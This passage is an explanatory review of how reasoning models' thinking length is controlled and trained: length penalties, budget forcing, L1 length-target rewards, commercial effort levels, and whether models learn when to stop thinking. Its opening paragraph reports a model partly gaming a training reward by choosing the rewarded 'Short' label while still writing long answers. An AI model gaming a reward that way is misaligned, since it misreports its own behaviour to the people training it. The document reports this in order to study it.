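Kassenaar and colleagues trained an earlier version of their method on Countdown, a number puzzle, using two labels, Short and Long, with no caps to enforce them. Within 30 to 50 steps, the model settled on a single label in every configuration. When the extra reward for Short was too large, the model chose Short but still wrote about 1,000 tokens, as many as under Long. This failure was only partly a case of gaming, because the reward also fell with length, so an answer that was actually short would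 have scored higher.

Kassenaar and colleagues attribute the failure to the puzzles. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and extra tokens didn't help on the puzzles that the model failed. No group of questions could be solved with a long attempt but not a short one, so the model couldn't learn from the rewards when longer thinking was worthwhile. The later version was trained on MATH, which does have such questions, and used length caps so that a Short answer failed if it ran too long.

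## Can thinking budgets be set from outside, and do models keep to them?

A length penalty fixes the tradeoff between tokens and accuracy during training, but a user may want a quick answer to one question and a careful answer to the next. A thinking budget is a limit or target for thinking tokens that the user can set with each request. Software can enforce the budget by intervening while the model writes, or a developer can train the model to follow a length stated in the prompt. Commercial products now mostly offer named effort levels, which don't correspond to a fixed number of tokens. These methods differ in how closely the length of the reasoning matches the request and in how much the model itself decides when to stop.

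### Cutting a chain off

A reasoning model ends its chain of thought by writing a special marker, then gives its answer. The marker is a token like any other, so the program that runs the model can enforce a limit by inserting the marker once the model has used its budget of thinking tokens. The model then continues from there. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, optionally add the words "Final Answer:" to prompt the model for its best answer so far. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025), the program starts to raise the marker's probability at about 95% of the budget, so that the model may end its thinking itself, and forces the marker only at the limit.

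No chain of thought can exceed a limit that cuts it off, but the model has no advance information about the limit. It may start a long method when a rougher one would have fit, and be cut off before that method produces a result.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether stating the limit in the prompt helps a model keep to it. They had built their main model, s1-32B, by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 1,000 chains of thought from a Google Gemini model, without reinforcement learning. For this test, they trained a version on prompts that also stated a limit, such as "Think for up to 2048 tokens". They set each example's limit by rounding its chain's length up to a power of two. The table shows the results on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME.

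| Limit in the prompt | Tokens, no cut-off | Accuracy, no cut-off | Tokens, with cut-off | Accuracy, with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 26.7% | 1,024 | 3.3% |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | 30.0% | 2,048 | 30.0% |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 33.3% | 4,031 | 33.3% |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | 33.3% | 5,664 | 33.3% |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 40.0% | 6,330 | 40.0% |

Without a cut-off, the model averaged between 7,100 and 8,300 tokens whatever limit the prompt set. Muennighoff and colleagues give it a control score of 40%, because two of the five averages fell within the limit. Those two limits were higher than the model's usual length, so the score isn't evidence that the model adjusted to the limits.

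When cut off at 1,024 tokens, the model solved only one of 30 problems. When cut off at 2,048, it solved nine, as many as when it averaged 7,158. Accuracy in the third column rises from eight problems to twelve while length stays flat, so differences of a few problems can arise here without any change in thinking time. The equal scores are therefore weak evidence that the extra 5,000 or so tokens per problem contributed nothing. The version trained on stated limits was also weaker than s1-32B, which solved 50% of the problems with an average of 6,109 tokens.

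Muennighoff and colleagues then tried setting the limit in steps of roughly 100 tokens, with a countdown written into the chain of thought. The model often overran this limit too, and sometimes continued to "-1 steps left". When the program enforced the limit, the model wrote longer steps when it was allowed fewer, averaging 96 tokens per step with a limit of 16 steps and 56 with a limit of 256.

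### Keeping a chain open

The program can also use the same marker to make the model think longer. When the model tries to end its chain, the program removes the marker, adds the word "Wait" and lets the model go on. In one example, s1-32B counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question and counted three. Muennighoff and colleagues call both interventions budget forcing.

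Forcing s1-32B to keep thinking raised its accuracy on the AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems to 17. The gain levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and too many can send the model into repetitive loops. On MATH500, accuracy stayed at 93.0% after two forced continuations with "Wait", but it fell to 90.2%, a loss of 14 problems, when the program removed the end-of-thinking marker and added nothing. On the AIME, the model solved one more problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm" or "Alternatively".

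*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a new token trained for the purpose. The new token improved accuracy more than "Wait" did in cases where "Wait" helped, but brought no statistically significant gain where "Wait" didn't help. Whether forcing a model to keep thinking helps therefore seems to depend more on the model and the problems than on the wording.

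An experimenter can combine the two interventions to hit an exact length. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) keeps adding "Wait" until the chain reaches the target length, then lets it end. Zhou and colleagues used a similar combination to plot accuracy against budget on the AIME.

Budget forcing is useful for research because it sets a chain's length regardless of how the attempt is going. Muennighoff and colleagues compared it with sampling s1-32B repeatedly until a chain came in under a token limit, which took an average of 655 attempts per problem when the limit was 3,500 tokens. With repeated sampling, accuracy fell as the limit rose, whereas with budget forcing it rose with length. They suggest that the chains that end early are mostly the ones that were on the right track from the start. Longer thinking therefore appears to help the same model when the experimenter sets the length,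 and to hurt it when the length depends on how the attempt goes.

### Training a model to meet a stated length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning to make a model follow the number in its prompt. They started from DeepScaleR and added a sentence such as "Think for 2000 tokens" to each question. The target varied at random between 100 and 4,000. Training used GRPO with the reward

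$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,\lvert n_{\text{target}} - n \rvert$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is the length of the response, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction therefore subtracts 0.3.

This reward trains the model to use its whole budget as well as to stay within it. If the target is 3,600 tokens and the model can solve the problem in 600, stopping there earns a reward of 0.1, while writing another 3,000 tokens before giving the same answer earns 1. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the reward encourages the model to match the target even when fewer tokens would do. They call the model trained this way L1-Exact.

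A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as an upper limit. They trained it for another 120 steps, after the 700 that produced L1-Exact, mainly with the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

where "clip" keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is again 0.0003, a right answer earns 0.5 at the limit, 0.8 when it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 when it is 1,000 tokens longer. From about 1,700 tokens below the limit, it earns the full 1 and further savings bring nothing. Using the last 1,000 tokens before the limit pays only if they multiply the chance of success by more than 1.6, for instance from 50% to over 80%. So L1-Max has a fairly steep length penalty built into it, and the number in the prompt decides where the penalty begins.

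The next table shows how closely L1-Exact kept to targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, before and after 500 more steps of training.

| Questions | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Mean error, more training | Root-mean-square error, more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

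Aggarwal and Welleck emphasise an error of 3%, but this compares the average length with the target, so chains that are too long cancel out chains that are too short. The root-mean-square error, 18.4%, avoids this cancellation and is the better guide to how far the length would be from the target on a single question. At a target of 2,048 tokens, 18.4% is about 380 tokens.

That is still far better than the version of s1 trained on stated limits, and it shows that Muennighoff and colleagues went too far in saying that current models can't count tokens. That version of s1 only imitated examples whose lengths fell into broad ranges. Aggarwal and Welleck's model learned to control the length of its output because its reward depended directly on that length. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' model learned to predict its own lengths once its reward depended on the prediction.

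Length control carried over less well to subjects outside mathematics. The model missed by the most when given high targets on tasks such as the general-knowledge test, where Aggarwal and Welleck say long chains are mostly unnecessary. It presumably fell short of those targets, perhaps because it had nothing useful to add or because it had never been trained to fill a budget on such questions.

Aggarwal and Welleck report these results on two years of the AIME. The rows without a stated target are presumably for the longest target, 3,600 tokens.

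| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 40.2% | 27.3% |
| DeepScaleR, further trained with a 4,000-token cap | 32.1% | 25.4% |
| L1-Exact | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| L1-Max | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| L1-Exact, target of 1,024 | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| L1-Max, target of 1,024 | 16.3% | 11.9% |

On this reading, L1-Exact gained 14.6 and 10.2 points from about 2,600 more tokens, and both gains exceed the illustrative minimum of three points per thousand tokens. Length control also seems to have lowered accuracy on these hard problems, because both L1 models scored three to seven points below the model trained under the same cap without length targets. Over all four mathematics tests, L1-Exact was about one point behind that model. L1-Max matched it, often with far fewer tokens than L1-Exact and sometimes with half as many.

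Aggarwal and Welleck found that L1 was 20 to 25 points more accurate than DeepScaleR with budget forcing at 512 and 1,024 tokens. At an average of about 820 tokens, the small L1-Max scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on the four mathematics tests, 47.8% against 45.6%. They attribute L1's advantage over budget forcing to chains that fit the limit instead of breaking off in the middle. That is probably the main reason, but L1 had also been trained to reason briefly and DeepScaleR had not. A fairer comparison would apply budget forcing to the version of DeepScaleR trained with the 4,000-token cap.

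A longer target also changed what the model wrote. Words that signal self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent per token in responses of 4,096 tokens as in responses of 512. Most words that signal exploration became less frequent, although "alternatively" did not. So when a prompt asked for more thinking, the model devoted a larger share of its text to checking and, by this rough measure, a smaller share to looking for new ideas.

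At least one commercial developer, the South Korean company Naver, has reported using this method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the L1-Exact reward and about 100 with the L1-Max reward. Naver used five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, and said it added this stage because reinforcement learning often leads models to overthink.

### Effort settings in products

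In their late-2026 developer guides, OpenAI and Anthropic steer users towards named effort levels. OpenAI lists seven values, from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", and each model accepts some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five for that model, starting at "low", so users can't switch its reasoning off, while users of the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra can choose "none". According to OpenAI, the models also adapt by themselves at every level, using fewer tokens on simpler tasks.

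OpenAI's users can also set a token limit, but unlike the cut-off in *s1*, it covers the hidden reasoning and the visible answer together, and the response ends when the model reaches it. This can happen before the model has written any of its answer, and the user still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI suggests that users who are starting out leave at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. The limit caps what a response can cost, but it is a poor way to get a shorter chain of thought.

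Anthropic has moved away from numerical thinking budgets. Users of earlier Claude models could set how many tokens the model was allowed to use for thinking. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic recommended the effort setting instead, and Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 return an error if a request contains a thinking budget. Anthropic's *migration guide* says the old parameter has no direct replacement, because the model now determines when and how much to think on each request.

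Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from "low" to "max", and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level, Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than at a higher level. The setting also affects how often the model uses tools. Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 at "low" is more likely to skip a search or a check in long agent tasks. A difference in accuracy between two levels may therefore come from tool use rather than thinking.

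The thinking settings for Qwen and DeepSeek models can depend on which company runs them, since anyone may host a model whose weights are public. *Reasoning effort*, a guide from the hosting company Doubleword, describes a switch that users of Qwen models can add to the prompt to turn thinking off. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Doubleword accepts effort levels including "none", "low" and "high". A host can accept several levels even if the developer didn't train the model to behave differently at each one.

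OpenAI and Anthropic describe what each effort level is for, but they don't say how training produced those levels. Muennighoff and colleagues speculated in early 2025 that OpenAI might simply change the model's instructions to set the effort level. They tried this with s1-32B, and the results suggest that instructions alone are not enough.

| Instruction | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
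| Think for a short time | 30.0%, 8,033 tokens | 90.4%, 2,537 tokens | 56.6%, 4,177 tokens |
| None | 50.0%, 6,109 tokens | 93.0%, 3,298 tokens | 57.6%, 3,510 tokens |
| Think for a long time | 36.7%, 9,651 tokens | 91.4%, 3,875 tokens | 51.0%, 4,827 tokens |

Asking for longer thinking did produce more tokens than asking for shorter thinking. But on two of the three tests, asking for short thinking produced more tokens than giving no instruction about length, and both requests lowered accuracy on all three. The model tested was trained by imitation on 1,000 examples and had no practice with such instructions, so a commercial model might follow them better. More likely, though, developers train their models with the effort level in the prompt. They could do this by rewarding correct answers and applying a different length penalty at each level, with heavier penalties for lower effort.

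Higher effort doesn't always improve accuracy by much. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 makes most of its capability gains by "high", that gains above this level are uneven, and that "max" costs more than the level below it, often for only a small gain. Anthropic gives no figures, but the claim is credible because a company that charges by the token has no obvious reason to understate what its most expensive setting can do. Both companies advise users to compare levels on their own tasks. Hu and Wang found that the effort setting hardly changed how many tokens OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models used on arithmetic, so a model set to "high" hasn't necessarily thought longer, especially on questions that are easy for it.

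### How much of the decision is left to the model

A token target such as L1-Exact's sets the same length for every question, however much or little the thinking helps, while a penalty per token lets the model divide its thinking among questions. In the earlier example of an easy, a hard and a hopeless problem, a higher effort level might lower the penalty from 0.03 to 0.005 per block. The best policy would then add one block on the easy problem and at least one on the hard one, and still write none on the hopeless one. An effort level could work like this, or it could lengthen every chain by the same proportion.

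Token limits also affect measurements of how much thinking helps. Each time the length doubled, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount for both L1 and DeepScaleR with budget forcing, but the gain was about a third smaller for L1. Budget forcing understates how accurate short chains can be because it stops the model partway through its reasoning. The curve that Zhou and colleagues measured probably has the same fault at small budgets. Some of the gain it attributes to further thinking just recovers accuracy lost to the interruption, so a model trained for short budgets might gain less from continuing than the curve suggests.

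Commercial products make it even harder to tell what the model itself has learned. The length of a response may depend on the effort level, hidden instructions, or a router, which is a separate program that sends each question to one of several models or settings. OpenAI's "pro" mode adds together all the model work behind an answer, so a higher token count there doesn't necessarily mean one longer chain. Any of these could explain shorter answers to easy questions, so such answers don't by themselves show that reinforcement learning taught the model to judge the value of further thinking. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens each response used but hides their text, so outsiders can measure the length of the reasoning but can't see where the answer first appeared.

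A change in the default level can look like a change in the model. Claude Opus 5 runs at "high" by default, and Claude Opus 5.5 runs at "medium". Someone who sent the same questions to both without setting a level might find that the newer model thinks less and conclude that it had learned to stop sooner. Setting both to "high" wouldn't necessarily make the comparison fair, because the same level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models. Anthropic says this is true of Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

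## Does this amount to learned metareasoning?

The claim that reasoning models have learned metareasoning can mean three things. All three are about when a model stops thinking, but each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Useful variation: the model writes more where more writing helps | Across problems, chain length follows the gain in accuracy from further thinking |
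| Gain-based stopping: an internal estimate of whether more thinking will help controls when the model stops | The model contains such an estimate, distinct from an estimate of difficulty, and changing it changes when the model stops |
| Weighing: the model sets the expected gain against the price of tokens and the value of a right answer | On the same problem, length changes in the right direction when only the price or the stakes change |

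The earlier findings roughly support the idea that models vary their thinking length usefully. Models write more on harder problems, and on some of these, such as the puzzle about which two variables determine an outcome, they do much worse without the chain of thought. But they also wrote more on slow problems where removing the chain barely changed accuracy, gave more separate solutions to easy questions than to hard ones, and kept writing on visual puzzles that none of them solved. Length follows difficulty more closely than it follows the benefit of further thinking. Difficulty and benefit probably go together often enough to make the variation useful on problems that a model can sometimes solve.

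### A length set before the first word

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that a model sets the length of its chain in advance. They recorded the model's activations at the marker that opens the chain, before it had written any thinking tokens, and fitted a linear formula to predict from these activations how many would follow. On held-out MATH questions, predicted and actual lengths had a correlation of 0.84 for one of the models DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Correlations were above 0.8 across a range of model sizes.

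A chain's length could be predictable even if the model doesn't plan it, because activations that encode only a question's topic and difficulty would also allow a fair prediction. Sheng and colleagues therefore tried changing the activations. They averaged them over the questions at each of MATH's five difficulty levels and subtracted the average for the easiest level from each of the others. The four differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction and grew larger with difficulty. Adding a small multiple of this direction to the activations lengthened the chain, and subtracting it shortened the chain. These changes also affected the model's tendency to write the marker that ends its thinking.

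This is good evidence that something inside these models influences stopping. It is weaker evidence for gain-based stopping, because Sheng and colleagues found the direction by contrasting hard questions with easy ones, so it may simply represent difficulty. On MATH, difficulty and the gain from thinking mostly rise together, so the experiment can't separate them. A better test would use problems that are equally hard for the model but differ in whether more thinking would solve them.

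A moderate push towards longer thinking also raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, from 50.4% to 55.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 61.3% to 67.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. On MATH500, no model gained more than 0.7 points. If the models had already been thinking for as long as they could expect any gain, the push should have helped little, so they may have stopped too early on the AIME. However, four of the five models learned their long chains by imitation, and may have copied DeepSeek-R1's lengths without its ability to use them.

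Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, propose SAGE, a sampling method meant to bring out a model's unused potential for efficient reasoning. They report that mixing SAGE samples into reinforcement learning markedly improved accuracy and efficiency on several mathematical benchmarks. So the model could apparently produce good short chains before this training. But neither this result nor the probes of correctness described earlier show that a model can tell, while writing an ordinary chain, that it should stop.

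### What an outcome reward makes optimal

Whether a model stops at the right time depends on how much training penalizes each token, and the simplest training applies no penalty. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) states formally that when the outcome reward is 1 or 0, the expected reward is exactly the chance of success, with no term for length.

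As the earlier example with $\kappa = 0$ showed, a model that maximises such a reward should keep thinking as long as it expects any gain, however small, and has no reason to prefer stopping once no gain remains.

By this standard, the 12 further solutions that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for "2 plus 3" weren't a mistake, as long as they didn't make a wrong final answer more likely. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of resource-rational metareasoning, which means weighing the benefit of further thinking against the computation it uses. That is fair from the point of view of someone who pays for the tokens. But a model that had learned to make this tradeoff perfectly, in training that didn't penalize extra tokens, could write just as much. So overthinking alone doesn't disprove that models have learned metareasoning.

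Overlong thinking isn't evidence of metareasoning either, since a model that doesn't estimate the gain from more thinking could do the same out of habit. Errors that lose reward even when length isn't penalized are more informative. A model can stop while more thinking would still raise its chance of success, as the AIME results of Sheng and colleagues hint, or continue when more thinking lowers it, as Claude Opus 4 did on the fruit-counting questions.

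Using more tokens is penalty-free only while the model stays well below the length cap. In Ayoub and colleagues' formal account, the checker grades whatever the model has written when it reaches the cap. In practice, an attempt cut off there usually earns nothing for correctness, which creates a hidden penalty equal to the reward the model can expect to lose by running out of room.

Suppose the cap is 32,768 tokens and the model has an answer with a 90% chance of being right. At 5,000 tokens, another check might add, say, 0.1 percentage points to the risk of hitting the cap, so it is worth making if it raises the chance that the answer is right by at least about that much. At 31,000 tokens, the same check might add, say, 20 points to that risk. Even if the check made the answer certain to be right, the model would succeed only 80% of the time, so it should answer at once. A model that had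 learned this would cut its thinking short only near the cap. It would need to track its length and have information about the cap, which training doesn't normally provide. It may instead learn to be somewhat briefer throughout, as the AceReason-Nemotron model did when training began under a tight cap.

### Putting a small price on length

Ayoub and colleagues add a price by discounting the reward, which means multiplying it by a number slightly below 1 for each thinking token. If $p$ is the chance of success, $L$ is the average length of successful attempts and $\varepsilon$ is the small fraction of the reward lost per token, the expected reward is approximately

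$$p\,\bigl(1 - \varepsilon\,(L - 1)\bigr)$$

The table applies this to three illustrative policies.

| Policy | Chance of success | Average length of successes | No discount | ε = 0.000001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 4,000 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.768 |
| Medium | 80% | 2,000 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.784 |
| Short | 79% | 500 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.786 |

Without a discount, the long and medium policies tie. The weaker discount breaks the tie in favour of the medium policy, while the stronger one makes the short policy best even though it is less accurate. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, the best policy under a weak enough discount is always one of the most accurate and, among those, one with the shortest successful attempts.

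Ayoub and colleagues tested this with GRPO. On MATH, the discount cut the average answer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy went from 64.8% to 64.6%. On GSM8K, answers became 22% shorter and accuracy stayed at 91.1%. A separate experiment confirmed that too strong a discount can lower accuracy. They reported results for the discount that shortened answers most without reducing accuracy in training, which makes similar accuracy on the tests more likely. Their models also wrote hundreds of tokens rather than thousands. Even so, accuracy barely changed when answers lost about a fifth of their text, as one would expect if the outcome reward had put no penalty on that text.

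A discount gives a model little reason to give up on hopeless problems, because it takes nothing from a reward of zero. Suppose a discount removes 3% of the reward for every 1,000 tokens. On a problem with a 1% chance of success, another 1,000 tokens would lower the expected reward by only 0.0003, compared with 0.03 under the penalty used in earlier examples. Ayoub and colleagues say that a small penalty per token is equivalent to a discount, but this isn't quite right for attempts that fail.

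Once training penalizes longer reasoning, unnecessary thinking counts as an error by the training objective, so models trained this way offer a fairer test of metareasoning. The results described earlier are mixed. Several of these models shortened every kind of answer by about the same proportion. Others distinguished problems by apparent difficulty, but one of them shortened its thinking most on questions where the benefit of thinking still outweighed the penalty.

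### Rewarding progress

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, propose a different standard and a way to train for it. They divide a chain into episodes, which are stretches of thinking between words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". After each episode, they can force the model to answer and estimate its chance of success. They then compare that chance with the best achievable one and add up the shortfalls:

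$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \bigl(J^*_j - J_j\bigr)\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of episodes, $J_j$ is the chance of success if the model answers at point $j$, and $J^*_j$ is that chance under the best policy with the same number of episodes. Nobody knows the best policy, so Qu and colleagues set $J^*_j$ to 1 in their measurements.

In one illustrative chain of four episodes, the chance of success after each episode is 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. In another, it is 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Both end with a 90% chance of success, so their expected outcome reward is the same. Their regrets are 1.1 and 2.5, so the regret measure favours the first chain, which made its progress sooner.

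Training on regret directly would require knowing the best policy, so Qu and colleagues instead add a reward for progress, defined as the chance of success after an episode minus the chance before it. This is the gain term from the one-step rule, measured by experiment. In the reinforcement-learning version, the program interrupts a chain after a random number of episodes and samples two kinds of continuation, one that answers immediately and one that keeps thinking. Training then favours whichever kind gets more reward, a comparison between stopping and continuing that ordinary GRPO lacks.

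The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for two 1.5-billion-parameter models after further training. The first model had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and the second, DeepScaleR, was made from the first.

| Further training | DeepScaleR, AIME 2024 | DeepScaleR, five tests | R1 imitator, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 44.5% | 55.0% | 46.0% |
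| Length penalty | 40.3% | 50.8% | – |
| Progress reward | 47.2% | 55.9% | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues correctly describe the improvement as two to three times that from GRPO, but the two methods differ by only about one percentage point on average. They also report that, with a majority vote over several answers, models trained with GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens as models trained for progress to reach the same accuracy. Individual responses were only slightly shorter with the progress reward, and their length fluctuated around 5,000 tokens under both methods. That makes sense, because the progress reward still doesn't penalize using more tokens, so once answering and continuing to think succeed equally often, the reward favours neither.

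DeepScaleR was trained first with a cap of 8,000 tokens and later with a cap of 16,000. Their analysis found that the version from the end of the first stage had lower regret at nearly every budget than the later version. A tight cap apparently encourages a model to make progress sooner, even though the reward contains no term for length.

Qu and colleagues also applied their measure to a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose with each episode in chains of 6 to 10 episodes, but in chains of 41 to 45 it did not rise consistently and sometimes fell. This is weak evidence that the model stops at the wrong time, because long chains tend to come from hard problems and failing attempts. Stronger evidence comes from interrupting the long chains earlier, sampling several immediate answers and taking the most common one. This gave higher accuracy than letting the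 model continue its single chain with comparable compute. The model could therefore have used its remaining tokens better, although it had learned by imitating the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning.

Low regret is also not quite the same as good metareasoning. In the earlier example of a proof that needs two lemmas, the first two blocks of work don't raise the chance of success, so they earn no reward for progress. Qu and colleagues also keep the outcome reward, which still gives the model some reason to do that work.

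### Adaptation without a price

Hu and colleagues make the most direct case that metareasoning emerges without any reward for saving computation. They found that models tended to switch from testing pairs of variables to eliminating them as the puzzles grew. When given more trials, the models moved slightly back towards testing pairs. Hu and colleagues suggest that this was presumably because each trial then added less information, so elimination was no longer worth the extra effort. They call this resource rationality, the best use of limited capacity, and argue that it may arise in any large system optimised under constraints.

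An outcome reward could produce the same behaviour without the model weighing effort at all. Elimination requires the model to keep track of a long list, and a model that loses track gives a wrong answer. Training for accuracy alone would then favour whichever method the model can carry out reliably on a puzzle of a given size. A limit on what the model can track matters because it affects accuracy, whereas a penalty on computation would matter even if accuracy stayed the same. Hu and colleagues similarly note that the length of the reasoning may reflect limits on how well the model's attention maintains intermediate results. Their data are good evidence for useful variation but leave the other two claims open.

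Wang is more sceptical, and distinguishes recognising that a problem is hard from deciding how to allocate further work on it. On the visual puzzles, the models wrote more on problems that took people longer, but the models' long attempts tended to fail, while people's tended to succeed. Wang suggests that the models may keep expecting further search to help after people would not, or that they may expect the same gain but value it differently, since people also consider the time and effort of continuing.

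The second explanation is compatible with gain-based stopping. If a model's reward never depended on length, it is right to continue when it has plenty of unused tokens and even a small chance of success. A person with the same small chance has reason to do something else. Two equally good reasoners might therefore differ in the way Wang found if only one of them had a reason to save time. It would count against the models if they stopped when further thinking would have helped, or continued when it made success less likely, but one attempt per model and puzzle is too little data to tell whether either happened.

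### Whether the text is thinking

A more basic objection is that words such as "thinking" and "effort" assume too much. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop treating intermediate tokens as traces of thought. They accept that writing these tokens makes models more accurate, but they dispute that the tokens explain to a reader how the model reached its answer, or that the number of tokens measures how hard it worked.

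For part of their evidence, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find paths through mazes. The training text included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether each step the model wrote was valid. The validity of the steps was only loosely related to whether the solution was correct. Models trained on steps from a different maze stayed just as accurate or improved. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised accuracy further without necessarily making the written steps more valid.

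They also gave a model trained on complex mazes some trivial ones with no walls between the start and the goal. A* needs very little computation to solve these, but the model often wrote extremely long reasoning and sometimes filled all the space available. Length had appeared to follow difficulty on familiar kinds of maze. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that length is only weakly connected to the computation a problem needs.

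This is a warning that a model's varying lengths could look well adapted when it is only reproducing the lengths typical of its training problems, and that this might not show until the problems change. But the model also failed on these open mazes, which were easy for A*, so the long working could still reflect how difficult they were for the model. And a small network trained only on mazes may generalise much less well than a language model trained on text about many subjects.

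Kambhampati, who reviewed DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, objected in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that an outcome reward doesn't single out the productive part of a chain. He called it strange to train this way and "delude yourself that it learned something about the process." That goes too far if it means that outcome rewards can't shape the process at all. On average, they reinforce habits that make right answers more common, as in the earlier example of self-checking.

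The objection does limit what counts as evidence. If a model writes "I should check this again", that doesn't show that it expects a check to help. But the case for metareasoning doesn't have to depend on the meaning of the text. An experimenter can measure whether another thousand tokens raises the chance of success without assuming that they describe a thought. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves suggest treating the tokens as a learned addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more probable. One can still ask whether a longer addition helps enough to justify the extra computation, and whether the model stops adding tokens at the right point.

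They also argue that a model has no internal state in which a sudden insight could occur, because each pass through the network differs from the previous one only by the token just added. This shows that the model keeps no separate memory of its progress. But the network could still estimate its progress afresh from the text at each token, and the probes described earlier do find information about correctness in its activations.

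### Habits that need no calculation

A model might stop at good moments without calculating the value of anything. Because an exact calculation can use more computation than it saves, a simple rule that usually gives the right result may be better. Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people use such a rule, which he called "satisficing". As Hu and colleagues summarise it, people set a standard and stop at the first option that meets it, which requires a comparison at each step but no forecast. De Sabbata and colleagues cite a series of studies that use rational metareasoning to explain how people allocate mental effort. Such an explanation can describe which behaviour is best without claiming that people perform the calculation.

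*Settle* (2026) shows how a developer can train such a habit. A program prompts the model for a short answer at successive points in complete chains. It then trains the model to write its end-of-thinking marker at points where the answer has become stable, and to continue at earlier points. When the trained model answers new questions, it writes the marker once that has become the probable next token, and nothing checks its answers or estimates the gain from thinking longer. In the reported tests, the method balanced accuracy and length better than the other stopping methods it was compared with.

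Stability is a sensible basis for this habit, because if the answer is never going to change, further thinking gains nothing, whether the answer is right or wrong. But the habit fails when further thinking would change the answer without improving it. On a hopeless problem where the model keeps switching between wrong answers, training on the same labels would teach it to continue.

Stopping can therefore be gain-based without an explicit calculation, as long as the signal that triggers the marker follows the expected gain across a wide range of problems. Weighing also requires the habit to depend on the penalty for using tokens and the value of a right answer. Both stay fixed when the model trains on single questions, each worth 1 and with no penalty for length, so there is no reason to expect it to learn to respond to them.

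The shared-budget exams, in which effort barely followed randomly assigned points, fit this. Reacting to difficulty instead of planning for it, which Fan and colleagues criticize in the models, is not a fault in itself, since the one-step rule also decides as the thinking proceeds. It falls short in an exam because a model has to compare the next step on one question with a first step on another. Effort levels in commercial products are a more promising place to look for models that weigh the benefit of more thinking against the tokens it uses. If developers do train each level with its own length penalty, the level indicates how heavily length is penalized, and the model could learn a different stopping habit for each one.

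### Assigning budgets at random

Wang proposes an experiment that would measure the gain from further thinking directly. The experimenter takes one model and one problem, runs the model many times, and assigns each run a token budget at random. When the model finishes or reaches its budget, the same procedure always elicits its final answer. The quantity to estimate is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{do}(B = b),\ \text{model},\ \text{problem})$$

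where $B$ is the budget and "do" means that the experimenter sets it. Random assignment keeps the budget from depending on how an attempt is going.

| As the budget grows | What it would show | If tokens are free | If tokens have a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | Further thinking helps on average, even if many long attempts fail | Continuing is right | Right if the gain exceeds the price |
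| Accuracy levels off while chains keep growing | The extra text adds little | No error | Wasteful |
| Accuracy falls | Further thinking replaces right answers with wrong ones | An error | A worse error |

Wang discusses the first two results, and the third follows from the same reasoning. The condition that chains keep growing matters because a budget lets the model think longer but doesn't force it to. If the model stops by itself below the budget, accuracy will also level off, and the experiment won't show what further thinking could have achieved.

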